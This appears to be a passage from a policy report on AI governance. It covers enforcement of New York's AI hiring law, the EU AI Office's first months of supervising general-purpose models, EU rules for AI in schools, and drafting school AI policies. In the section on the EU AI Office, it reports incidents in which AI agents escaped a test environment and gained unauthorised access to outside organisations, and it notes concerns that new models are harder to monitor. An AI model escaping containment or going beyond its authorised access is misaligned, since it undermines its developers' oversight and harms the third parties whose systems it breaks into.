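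Critics of the gap picture are right about principles, as Mittelstadt's argument about contested words also suggests, but their criticism applies much less to requirements. If a company's rule requires a chatbot to delete conversations after two hours, but the chatbot keeps them for a month, anyone can measure the gap.

Some interviewees also describe ordinary failures. One developer knew the project needed close contact with its future users but had no money or mandate for it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel include such cases in their account, but the word "gap" describes them well enough. The study also relies on what people said about their own work and includes no interviews with survivors of trafficking.

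The danger in saying that practice gives principles their meaning is that an organisation could treat whatever it already does as the right interpretation. The investigator's view of privacy also grew out of practice. To guard against this, Do-Ngoc and Carmel propose bringing in people from outside the profession, including those the system affects, and making sure they can change decisions. The law also sets limits, however sincerely an organisation interprets its own principles.

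### What this changes in the procedure

This mostly changes when the assessment starts and what goes into it. An organisation still needs an inventory, sign-off by a named person and someone who can stop a project.

Many ethical choices look technical when a team makes them. An interviewee who worked on vulnerability scores for police and border agencies pointed out that if a system prioritises only women and children, a man can never count as highly vulnerable. A committee that sees only the finished system may check how accurately it applies these categories without asking who chose them. The assessment should therefore begin when the team chooses the problem and the data, and the team should record which options it rejected and why.

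Reviewers also need to find out where a concern disappeared, because the remedy depends on it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four places:

- **Nobody noticed it.** One interviewee, asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, had almost nothing to say. The project needs people with other experience when it defines the problem.
- **Something else outweighed it.** An interviewee who worked on supply-chain software said that "we still need to drive revenue first". The organisation should record who made the trade-off, whose interests came first and on what grounds.
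- **Nobody could act on it**, or everyone thought it was someone else's job. Here the remedy is money, authority and a clear division of duties between the developer and the user.
- **It didn't last.** Some tools stopped when staff left. Someone has to own the safeguard after the project ends, and reviewers should check that it is still there.

Ethics training might help with the first of these, but it would do little for a developer who has no budget.

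If people learn what a principle means by applying it, the committee should also record its decisions and use them to revise the organisation's policy. Suppose it decides that a 3-point gap is too large for final exams but acceptable for homework. The policy should then include that distinction so that the next team doesn't have to work it out again.

The hardest choices to review are those that leave nothing to inspect, such as a decision not to collect certain data. Suppose the vendor of the marking system decides, to protect privacy, never to collect pupils' home language. A reviewer who looks only at the data the system uses will find no problem, but the vendor's own records cannot be used to detect the 5-point gap. Canada's revised questionnaire asks whether anyone has decided to exclude certain data, and why. Reviewers would learn from the vendor's answer that the schools have to run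 the check themselves.

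## Supervising and enforcing the rules

If the vendor never collects pupils' home language, unfair marks stay hidden unless schools run the re-marking check themselves. Suppose a ministry makes the check compulsory, and one school quietly stops running it because its English teachers have no time. Five conditions have to hold before anyone can put that right:

1. Someone outside the school has a way to learn of the breach. Pupils won't complain about a check they have never heard of, so the ministry would have to inspect schools or make them file their results.
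2. The inspector has access to the evidence, including the vendor's own tests if the school doesn't hold them.
3. The inspector can judge that evidence, for example by noticing that a school re-marked only its best essays.
4. The sanction outweighs the gain, allowing for the chance of getting away with it. If a vendor saves €40,000 by skipping a test, a €100,000 fine deters it only if the chance of paying the fine is above 40%.
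5. The person harmed has a route to a remedy. A fine paid to the ministry doesn't correct anyone's mark.

New York City's hiring law does badly on nearly all of these. The EU's supervision of general-purpose models does better on paper, but it is only four months old.

### Employers that publish nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports a search for the bias audits and applicant notices that New York's Local Law 144 requires. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers, searching as a job-seeker would and spending up to 30 minutes on each. The team found audits from 18 employers, notices from 13, and both from only 11.

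It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of the employers broke the law, but nobody can tell from these figures. An employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and it doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, because one gives the score more weight than the other. An employer without a visible audit may:

- use no such tool
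- not know about the law
- believe that the law doesn't cover its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be keeping it private
- have complied by sending applicants the notice by email or post
- have posted the documents where nobody can find them

Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't count the ones that don't.

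The team also emailed employers through the magazine publisher Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, which is a legal way to avoid an audit. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not be representative of shops or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

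Some employers probably did hide bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post the audit. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Employers keeping bad results private would produce this pattern, but Wright and colleagues say their data can't prove that this happened.

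Still, some employers have an incentive not to publish their results. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, which could cost it far more. The fourth condition therefore fails for the employers with the worst results, even before allowing for the small chance of a fine.

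### One problem or seventeen

New York State's Comptroller audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and published the results on 2 December 2025. The most detailed summary is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. No court has ruled on these potential violations, and the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But a few borderline cases cannot explain a difference this large.

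In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to fill the gap. Lack of money explains only part of the problem, because the department also left inexpensive help unused. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it neither used its formal enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, which was available to it, when it assessed possible violations.

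The choice of companies was also odd. The department took the 32 from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. It therefore left out employers that had not published audits, which are the main difficulty in Wright and colleagues' study.

For everything else, the department waited for complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that it received two in the audit period. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

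The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Two complaints in two years is almost worthless as evidence either way. The number could be that low because nearly every employer obeyed the law, or because the helpline lost most calls and applicants couldn't tell that software had scored them.

Access to evidence is a problem even for the auditors whom employers hire. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. The vendor usually holds the model and its training data, but the law places duties only on employers and employment agencies.

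The law gives an applicant no right to sue. DCWP's complaint page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists three things she can report: a missing audit, summary or notice. To challenge an unfair rejection by a properly audited tool, she has to use a different law.

### What the department has changed

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, train staff, keep better records, get technical advice from the city's technology office and check that employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools.

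The department refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported breaches, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These are serious omissions. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it.

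The department's leadership and budget have since changed. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, said that in May 2026 the department had 409 staff and permission to employ 561, the most in its history. He named more than a dozen businesses the department had acted against but did not mention Local Law 144.

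The extra capacity has produced results elsewhere. In September the city announced that it had recovered $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026). A new data research division helped win the money, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

There is less sign of change for hiring tools. In November the law firm WilmerHale warned clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that algorithmic decisions were among Levine's early priorities, and advised them to list their automated hiring tools. This is a forecast by lawyers who sell compliance advice, not evidence of enforcement. In August 2026 the department's complaint page still carried a note that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. A council bill from May would create an AI oversight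 office inside the department with its own complaint portal, but the office could only recommend penalties.

### The EU's first four months

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict access to the market and impose fines. In September a Commission spokesman said it could also require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) quotes him in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* as telling providers "to get their house in order".

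The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Yearly turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The fixed amount applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a smaller company can lose a larger share of its revenue. These amounts are maximums, and the actual fine could be much lower. Losing access to European customers would probably hurt a company with €10 billion in turnover more than a €300 million fine.

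The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got its powers. Providers of the most capable models got extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were harder to answer than that suggests. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and had found the supervisors very cooperative until then.

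On 1 September the Commission confirmed that the requests had gone to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The questions covered safety, copyright and transparency. Those on copyright and transparency went especially to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had stayed away from voluntary talks with the office. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer.

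The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted the most attention. In the summer, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office wrote to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Euronews report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models already on the EU market, and a model can do damage during testing, before its release.

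By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to the news site Rapporteur, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

This is a faster start than New York's, although sending letters is the easiest of the office's powers to use. The office also has better ways to learn of breaches, since it has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model. But the incidents it is asking about had already made headlines worldwide, so they don't show whether the office would have noticed a breach the press hadn't reported.

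The Commission has strong legal powers to obtain evidence, but they are untested in practice. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by several researchers and two members of the European Parliament, complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. The situation somewhat resembles New York's, where employers also decide what to disclose, but the Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluation when a provider doesn't disclose something.

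How often the office can do this depends on its staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one evaluator for each provider that received a letter, and some of those providers release several models a year. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

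The Act does least for people who are harmed. They can complain to the office, but a fine on the provider doesn't compensate them, and they have to sue under other law to get damages.

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, will supervise most high-risk systems, including the school's marking software. Member states were due to designate these authorities by August 2025, but so many were late that legislators cited the delays as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The authorities now have until December 2027 to hire people who can judge whether a test for marking errors is sound.

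From that date, they will at least get some information without having to look for it, because certain deployers must send their national authority an assessment of how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. The Commission is consulting on a standard form until 15 January 2027. If everyone uses the same form, an authority that knows which deployers must send one can easily see which haven't.

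### The age filter that an older law caught

Regulators can sometimes use existing law to act on AI. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled an age discrimination case against iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. Wright and colleagues describe it as the first case of algorithmic hiring bias. The EEOC alleged that the company had set its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants.

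The software immediately rejected one applicant. She exposed the filter by sending an otherwise identical application with a later date of birth, which got her an interview. The EEOC sued in 2022 under a 1967 law, before New York had begun enforcing its own. The company agreed to pay the rejected applicants $365,000, or $1,825 each if 200 of them shared it equally.

All five conditions more or less held. An applicant found the breach and had the evidence, the agency's lawyers knew discrimination law, and the people harmed got some money. Local Law 144's audits don't cover age, so they would have missed the filter even if the law had been perfectly enforced.

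The case was unusually easy, however. The software applied a fixed age limit, so it barely counts as AI, and changing one date was enough to expose it. A system that has learned to prefer certain career histories might disadvantage older applicants without any single setting causing it.

Two lawsuits against vendors test how far older laws apply to AI hiring systems. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the question in *Mobley v. Workday* as whether an AI vendor, rather than the employer, can face discrimination claims under state law. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, the question is whether a company that scores applicants has the same duties as one that compiles credit reports. If the applicants win, the older laws will apply to vendors, which New York's law does not cover.

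Older laws also depend on officials who are willing to enforce them. Mills reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main US law on workplace discrimination. Applicants' right to sue gives them some protection if a new government stops enforcing the law, but lawsuits are slow, and most people rejected by a tool will never know enough to bring one.

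The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy in New York also emphasises enforcing the city's existing laws. This makes sense for an agency with experienced investigators and a consumer protection law that covers all deceptive practices. But it doesn't help with a duty that no existing law contains, such as testing a marking system before a school uses it.

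### Would more inspectors have been enough?

Many people who work on regulation think enforcement capacity matters more than the text of the rule. The Comptroller's audit is good evidence for this, because two sets of reviewers applied the same law to the same companies and got very different results. Better wording wouldn't have helped reviewers who didn't use their own workbook. The DoorDash recovery is weaker evidence for the same view, because that case involved a different law as well as more staff.

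Others mostly blame the law's text. In an article by SHRM, an association for human resources staff, the journalist and author Hilke Schellmann called Local Law 144 "absolutely toothless", citing the wide discretion it gives employers. The article also says that the law's scope narrowed late in the drafting. More inspectors could ask silent employers how they use their software, but an employer that gives the score slightly less weight than its other criteria would have a complete defence. Full compliance by covered employers would produce many more published audits, but the law would still not prohibit a bad result.

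On this evidence, a rule's text limits what it can achieve, and how much of that it does achieve depends on the regulator's capacity. New York's rule is so weakly written that hiring 100 inspectors would help applicants only modestly. The EU, by contrast, has broad legal powers over general-purpose models but only a 36-person unit to use them, so more staff would probably do more good than another amendment.

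A law's wording can also reduce the capacity needed to enforce it. New York could require every employer above a certain size to file one page a year, either linking to its audit or explaining why it thinks the law doesn't apply. Failing to file would itself be a breach, and a clerk could spot it without knowing anything about AI. Investigators could spend their time on the explanations that look doubtful. A public register would also have spared researchers their months of searching.

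The ministry with 3,000 schools can do the same arithmetic before it issues the re-marking rule. Suppose it can afford five inspectors, each visiting three schools a week for 40 weeks a year. They will see 600 schools a year, so each school can expect a visit every five years, and a head of English who skips the check will probably get away with it for some time. If schools must also upload their 100 paired marks each term, the ministry can automatically list the missing files and calculate the gap in the others. The inspectors can then visit the schools with missing files, those with gaps just below 3 points and a random sample of the rest, and re-mark a few essays at each to see whether the uploaded marks are genuine.

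Pupils still need a remedy. Whenever a school exceeds the limit, the rule could require teachers to re-mark the affected group's essays from that term and correct the marks, even if no one complained. This would take the school far more time than running the check, which is another reason to choose the vendor carefully.

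## Laws and public guidance on AI in education

The ministry's re-marking rule is invented, but schools and universities in the EU already have legal duties when they use AI. They may not use it to read students' emotions, they must help their staff understand it, and they must still obey data protection and discrimination law. Detailed duties for exam-scoring tools start in December 2027. Most of what international bodies have published about AI in schools is only advice.

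### The ban on reading emotions

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Eduverse's guide for education technology companies.

The ban on emotion recognition covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, as the definitions in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* show. A school therefore can't use webcams to estimate which pupils are bored, but the ban doesn't cover software that looks for signs of boredom in the wording of their essays.

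The Commission's guidelines give examples from education. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* notes that an institution may not use emotion recognition in admission tests. EPALE, the EU's online platform for adult learning, adds that schools may not use it on their teachers. Eye-tracking software that looks for forbidden notes in an online exam is allowed if it infers no emotions. It will still be high-risk, because monitoring students during tests is on the Act's list.

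Psychological research supports a ban rather than an accuracy test. *Governing AI in Education*, by Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues, cites research showing that the link between facial expressions and feelings varies with context, culture and the individual. A system could therefore score well on labelled photographs and still misjudge a pupil who frowns when she concentrates.

### Which education tools are high-risk

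Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current list. In education, an AI system is high-risk if its intended use is to:

- decide admissions or assign people to institutions
- evaluate learning outcomes, including to steer what someone learns next
- assess what level of education someone will receive or can get into
- monitor tests for prohibited behaviour

The list applies at all levels, from primary school to university. The second item covers more than exams. A maths program that chooses each pupil's next exercise based on their earlier answers probably counts, even if it isn't used for grading. A chatbot that helps teachers plan lessons is not on the list.

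A listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk and performs only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural step or preparation for someone else's assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Commission was supposed to explain these exceptions by 2 February 2026, but its draft guidelines came out on 19 May, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). One of the draft's examples, described in datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, is software that sorts school applications by the grade or level applied for. It is not high-risk because it doesn't judge whether any applicant is suitable.

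By the same reasoning, a tool that only checks whether every page of an exam script has been scanned should be exempt. The school's marking system gives essays their first mark, which is likely to influence the final one, so its vendor would struggle to argue that the system only does preparatory work for the teacher's decision.

A school can also become a provider by accident. For example, a head of department might tell staff to mark mock exams with a general chatbot that its maker never intended for marking. Under the rules in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The school might have to do the testing and paperwork that a software company normally does. The chatbot's maker doesn't have to give the school the technical documents if it has clearly ruled out high-risk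 uses. It is less clear whether one teacher trying this informally has changed the chatbot's purpose. A school that wants AI marking should buy a product sold for marking.

### Who does what for an exam-scoring tool

The table shows the main duties for a marking system sold as new after the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027.

| Stage | Vendor (provider) | School (deployer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
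| Before use | Tests and documents the system, completes the conformity assessment, attaches the CE mark and registers the system | Assesses the effects on pupils' fundamental rights and sends the result to the national authority |
| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Data | Checks the training data for bias | Makes sure that the data it puts in are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them |
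| Records | Keeps the technical documentation and any logs it controls | Keeps any logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Gives the school instructions | Tells pupils that it uses the system in deciding their marks |
| Problems | Corrects the system | Stops using it and informs the vendor and the authority |

Most schools will have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment, because it is compulsory for public bodies and for private bodies that provide public services. It must cover how the school will use the system and how often, which groups the system could harm and how, who oversees it, and what the school will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. Schools that count as public authorities must also register their use, and may not use a system that the vendor has not registered.

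Suppose the school runs its re-marking check in March 2028 and finds the 5-point gap between the two language groups. If the gap suggests a risk to pupils' rights, the school must suspend the system and tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay. If the gap breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights, it is also a "serious incident", which the school must report immediately.

But the Act doesn't require the re-marking check. It requires schools to monitor a system according to the vendor's instructions, and a vendor that never collects home language may not mention it there. A school could follow the instructions and still miss the gap. Before buying a system, a school should ask the vendor to include the check in the instructions.

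A pupil or parent can complain to the national authority and ask for an explanation of an individual decision based on a high-risk system. Fines for most breaches by providers and deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, but each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies. In some countries, a state school may therefore face a smaller fine than its vendor, or none.

### What the literacy duty asks of a school

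Any school that uses AI must support its staff's AI literacy, whether or not the system is high-risk. This duty covers staff and others who operate AI on the school's behalf, but not pupils. Since July 2026, schools have only had to take suitable measures, which depend on people's knowledge, the setting and whom the system affects. National authorities have supervised the duty since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's official answers, as quoted by the company blog 9am.

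Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) suggests dividing staff into three tiers according to how they use AI. In a school, all staff would learn what AI the school uses, what can go wrong and whom to tell. Teachers who have to use a system would also learn its limits and how to check its output. Those who oversee a high-risk system, such as the head of English, would learn to detect bias and to judge when to override the system. The school would assess their competence at least once a year.

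The literacy duty is vague and does not require any of this in that form, but this is a sensible reading of it. A half-hour video for all staff is a "measure", but it would be hard to defend as training for teachers whose approval turns an AI mark into an exam result. From December 2027, those teachers will also need the "necessary competence" to oversee the system, a stricter requirement than the literacy duty.

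Interface advises against introducing an AI literacy certificate yet, because the validated tests were built for students and the general public, and few have had more than basic checks. It also points out that an attendance record shows that training took place but not whether anyone understood it. The head could get better evidence of understanding from the planted-error test.

### Data protection and discrimination law

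Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a school needs a legal basis for giving pupils' essays to a vendor and may not hand over more personal data than the task requires. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the school must also assess that risk first.

The GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, and a final exam grade could easily qualify. A teacher who accepts 200 marks without reading any of the essays probably isn't involved enough to avoid this restriction. Evidence that teachers notice wrong marks is therefore also useful for showing compliance with the GDPR.

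Discrimination law is the law most relevant to the parent's complaint about unfair marks. An EU directive from 2000 bans discrimination by race or ethnic origin in education, including *indirect* discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. Pupils who speak another language at home often belong to an ethnic minority, though not always. If the marking system takes 5 points from mostly minority pupils for no reason related to their writing, the school may have to defend the system in court. National laws usually protect pupils on other grounds too, such as disability.

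Both laws apply now, so a pupil who is marked unfairly in 2026 can use them without waiting for the AI Act's high-risk rules. But she first has to suspect that something is wrong, which is hard when she sees only her own mark. The AI Act mainly adds a requirement that the vendor and the school look for problems before anyone complains.

### The Council of Europe's route to a law

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, is working on rules specifically for education. It started a project on AI and education in 2020 and held its first conference in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared. About 130 people attended a second conference in Strasbourg in October 2024. The Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2025) reports that participants unanimously agreed that regulation was essential. This is weak evidence of wider opinion, because people who attend a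 conference on regulating AI mostly favor regulation already.

The work then split in two, with one part dealing with teaching people about AI. A committee of education officials approved a draft recommendation in March 2026 and planned to have it adopted in June, according to the Council of Europe's *The Steering Committee for Education approves a landmark framework on AI Literacy* (2026). The Committee of Ministers adopted it in early September instead, as Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)12.

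The recommendation divides AI literacy into a human dimension (effects on rights, democracy and relationships), a technological one (how systems work) and a practical one (using them well). The human dimension gets the most weight, and the Council of Europe presents this as the difference from other frameworks, which mostly focus on technical skills. There are 22 guiding principles. Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026) lists seven things that governments should do:

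1. adopt this three-part model
2. bring laws, policies and curricula into line with it
3. involve the people affected
4. promote AI literacy throughout society
5. train professionals, especially teachers
6. translate the text and circulate it
7. review progress within five years

None of this is binding on governments or schools. An outsider could easily check whether a ministry had done the sixth and seventh items, but almost any ministry could claim to have done the fourth. Some of the principles are better suited to a classroom debate than to a curriculum. For example, one describes AI as unable to "truly think, understand or reason like humans", which philosophers and computer scientists dispute.

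The second part of the work could lead to binding rules. A committee of 15 experts, which first met in January 2026, has until the end of 2027 to complete a proposal for a legal instrument on the use of AI in education. The Council of Europe's *First Meeting of the Committee of Experts on AI and Education* (2026) lists three other tasks: a set of policy tools, a framework for evaluating educational technology, and guidelines on education data.

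A "legal instrument" could be a treaty or another recommendation. Even a treaty would probably take years to come into force, as the Council of Europe's general AI treaty has, so schools are unlikely to face binding duties from this work soon. Education ministers were due to set priorities for 2027–30 at a conference in Montenegro on 3 and 4 December 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Empowering educators for a democratic Europe in the digital age* (2026).

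### Other international advice

The EU's governments have also published advice through the Council of the EU, which is a different body from the Council of Europe. In May 2026 they called for teachers to remain at the centre of learning and to get training in AI, as EPR's *Council of the EU Calls for Increased AI literacy of Teachers* reports. In November they approved further conclusions on AI skills for people at every stage of life, announced in the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026). These conclusions are political statements and do not bind schools.

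The OECD's AI literacy framework, published in June 2026, sets out what primary and secondary pupils should learn, according to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools*. A ministry rewriting its curriculum will find it practical.

UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education and research covers equity, teachers' skills and responsible use of data. Chumachenko and colleagues note that the guidance encourages schools to redesign their assessments rather than rely on software that claims to detect AI writing. This is some of its most useful advice, because a school can act on it without waiting for a law or buying anything.

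### Turkey, England and the United States

Turkey has one of the more formal national systems for the ethical review of AI in education. EdTech Türkiye's *Artificial Intelligence in Education* explains that the directive governing this review has been in force since 22 October 2025. A high council sits at the top, with committees in provinces and districts and an ethics team in each school. Teachers and ministry offices must make sure the AI they use complies with the ministry's ethical principles, and complete an Ethical Declaration Form where required. An online system for submitting forms and recording reported violations was due to open on 2 February 2026.

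The Turkish system gives an inspector a dated form and the name of the person who filled it in. But the ministry's guidelines leave teachers to judge whether they need a form, a weakness the system shares with New York's hiring law. The person who fills in the form is also the person who wants to use the tool. Whether the system changes much will depend on how often a school team or district committee rejects a declaration.

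England relies mostly on guidance. The Department for Education lets schools decide whether to use generative AI, provided they meet their legal duties, such as child protection and data protection. It has also published safety expectations for AI products that schools can use when questioning vendors. Some countries leave even more to local decisions. At the 2024 conference in Strasbourg, a speaker described a member state where municipalities and teachers make most of the decisions, within a national education act and curriculum that don't recommend particular tools.

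In the United States, the federal government promotes AI education, while states and school districts make most of the rules. Many states only publish guidance, but Ohio required every public school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. The state can easily check whether a district has a policy, but a district can meet the requirement with a bad policy.

| | Turkey | England | United States |
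| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides on a tool | Teachers and officials, subject to ethics bodies | Schools | Mostly districts |
| Main form | Binding directive | Guidance, plus general law | State guidance, with a few state laws |
| Record an inspector could ask for | Declaration form | Whatever general law requires | The district's policy, if there is one |
| Main danger | Forms that nobody questions | Large differences between schools | Large differences between states and districts |

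An OECD review cited by Chumachenko and colleagues found that in 2024 most jurisdictions relied on non-binding guidance for generative AI in schools, and only a minority were proposing specific regulation. England and the United States are closer to this pattern.

### How many institutions have a policy

Surveys suggest that many schools had no written rules in 2025. In *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), the US research organisation RAND reported that 45% of school principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI, while 34% of teachers reported a policy or guidance on AI and academic integrity. The two groups answered different questions, so the difference doesn't show that teachers were unaware of their schools' policies.

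In a 2025 UNESCO survey of its network of university partners, nearly two-thirds of institutions had guidance on AI or were developing it. Only 19% had a formal policy, and another 42% were working on one. People in a UNESCO network are probably more interested in the subject than most academics, so the share for all universities may be lower. An earlier UNESCO survey, in 2023, found formal guidance at fewer than 10% of schools and universities. The two samples are too different to measure growth, though some growth seems very likely.

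All of these figures count documents, whether or not anyone follows them.

### Does education need its own law?

General law leaves some gaps in education. Pupils have to attend school and usually can't choose another marking system, and young children can't be expected to challenge one. Students at the 2024 conference said approaches to AI differed even within a single institution, and complained that paid subscriptions gave some of them an advantage. Speakers there argued that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR was written around children's rights in education.

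The biggest gap is that the AI Act doesn't require a product to help anyone learn. A vendor could meet every high-risk requirement with a fair, accurate and well-documented AI maths tutor that teaches pupils less than a textbook. The Council of Europe's preparatory study found that large-scale, independent evidence on the effectiveness and safety of AI in education was still lacking after more than a decade of use. An education law could require such evidence before a ministry makes a product compulsory.

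There are good reasons to keep such a law short. The AI Act already lists the uses most likely to affect a pupil's future, and schools haven't yet had to comply with the rules for those uses. A second set of forms would take teachers' time, and some would go unread. Rules about specific classroom tools would also quickly become outdated, and a teacher who knows the class can usually judge better than a legislator whether a chatbot helps with a lesson.

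A teacher's judgement works best when the teacher can see the result and change course the next day. It works badly for detecting a flaw in a marking system that appears only across hundreds of essays, or for assessing a contract that a ministry signs for 3,000 schools. A legislature that wants an education law should start with cases like these. It could require independent evidence that a compulsory product improves learning, separate results for each main group of pupils, and a way for families to challenge a mark. Schools could then decide whether pupils may use a chatbot for homework.

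## Writing and testing an AI policy for a school or university

School rules on using chatbots for homework need to be clear enough for a pupil to apply alone the night before a deadline. Many universities have published less specific policies. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (Mak, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 university policies and places them on a spectrum from statements of values to lists of duties and penalties. The University of Glasgow, for example, promises to help its students use AI tools "effectively, ethically, critically, and transparently". This is a reasonable aim, but it is too vague for anyone to tell whether they have complied with it.

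A school can get from an aim like this to a usable policy in seven steps:

1. Settle what each kind of task is for. A teacher testing French vocabulary has a reason to ban translation software that a history teacher may not have.
2. List the uses of AI, by staff as well as students: planning, finding sources, correcting grammar, rewriting, drafting, giving feedback, marking.
3. Decide which *policy layer* governs each use. A policy layer is a level of authority within an institution's rules, such as a binding policy, official guidance or the instructions for one assignment. Say which layer wins if two of them conflict.
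4. Set a *default rule*, which applies when the person entitled to decide has said nothing. "Ask your teacher" is not a default, because it gives no answer until the teacher replies.
5. State separately whether students may use AI and whether they must declare it.
6. Provide an appeal to someone who did not make the first decision.
7. Test the draft on concrete cases, and correct it before issuing it.

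It also helps to write down the reasons for expecting a rule to work. In *Understanding use of evidence in AI ethics guidelines development*, Knight examined 47 sets of ethics guidelines and found that only about a fifth discussed evidence for the strategies they recommended.

### Fifteen cases at 20 universities

The best model for the seventh step is an Australian study, *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026). Poudyal wrote 15 short cases of students using AI and checked each against the published rules of 20 universities, which gave 300 classifications.

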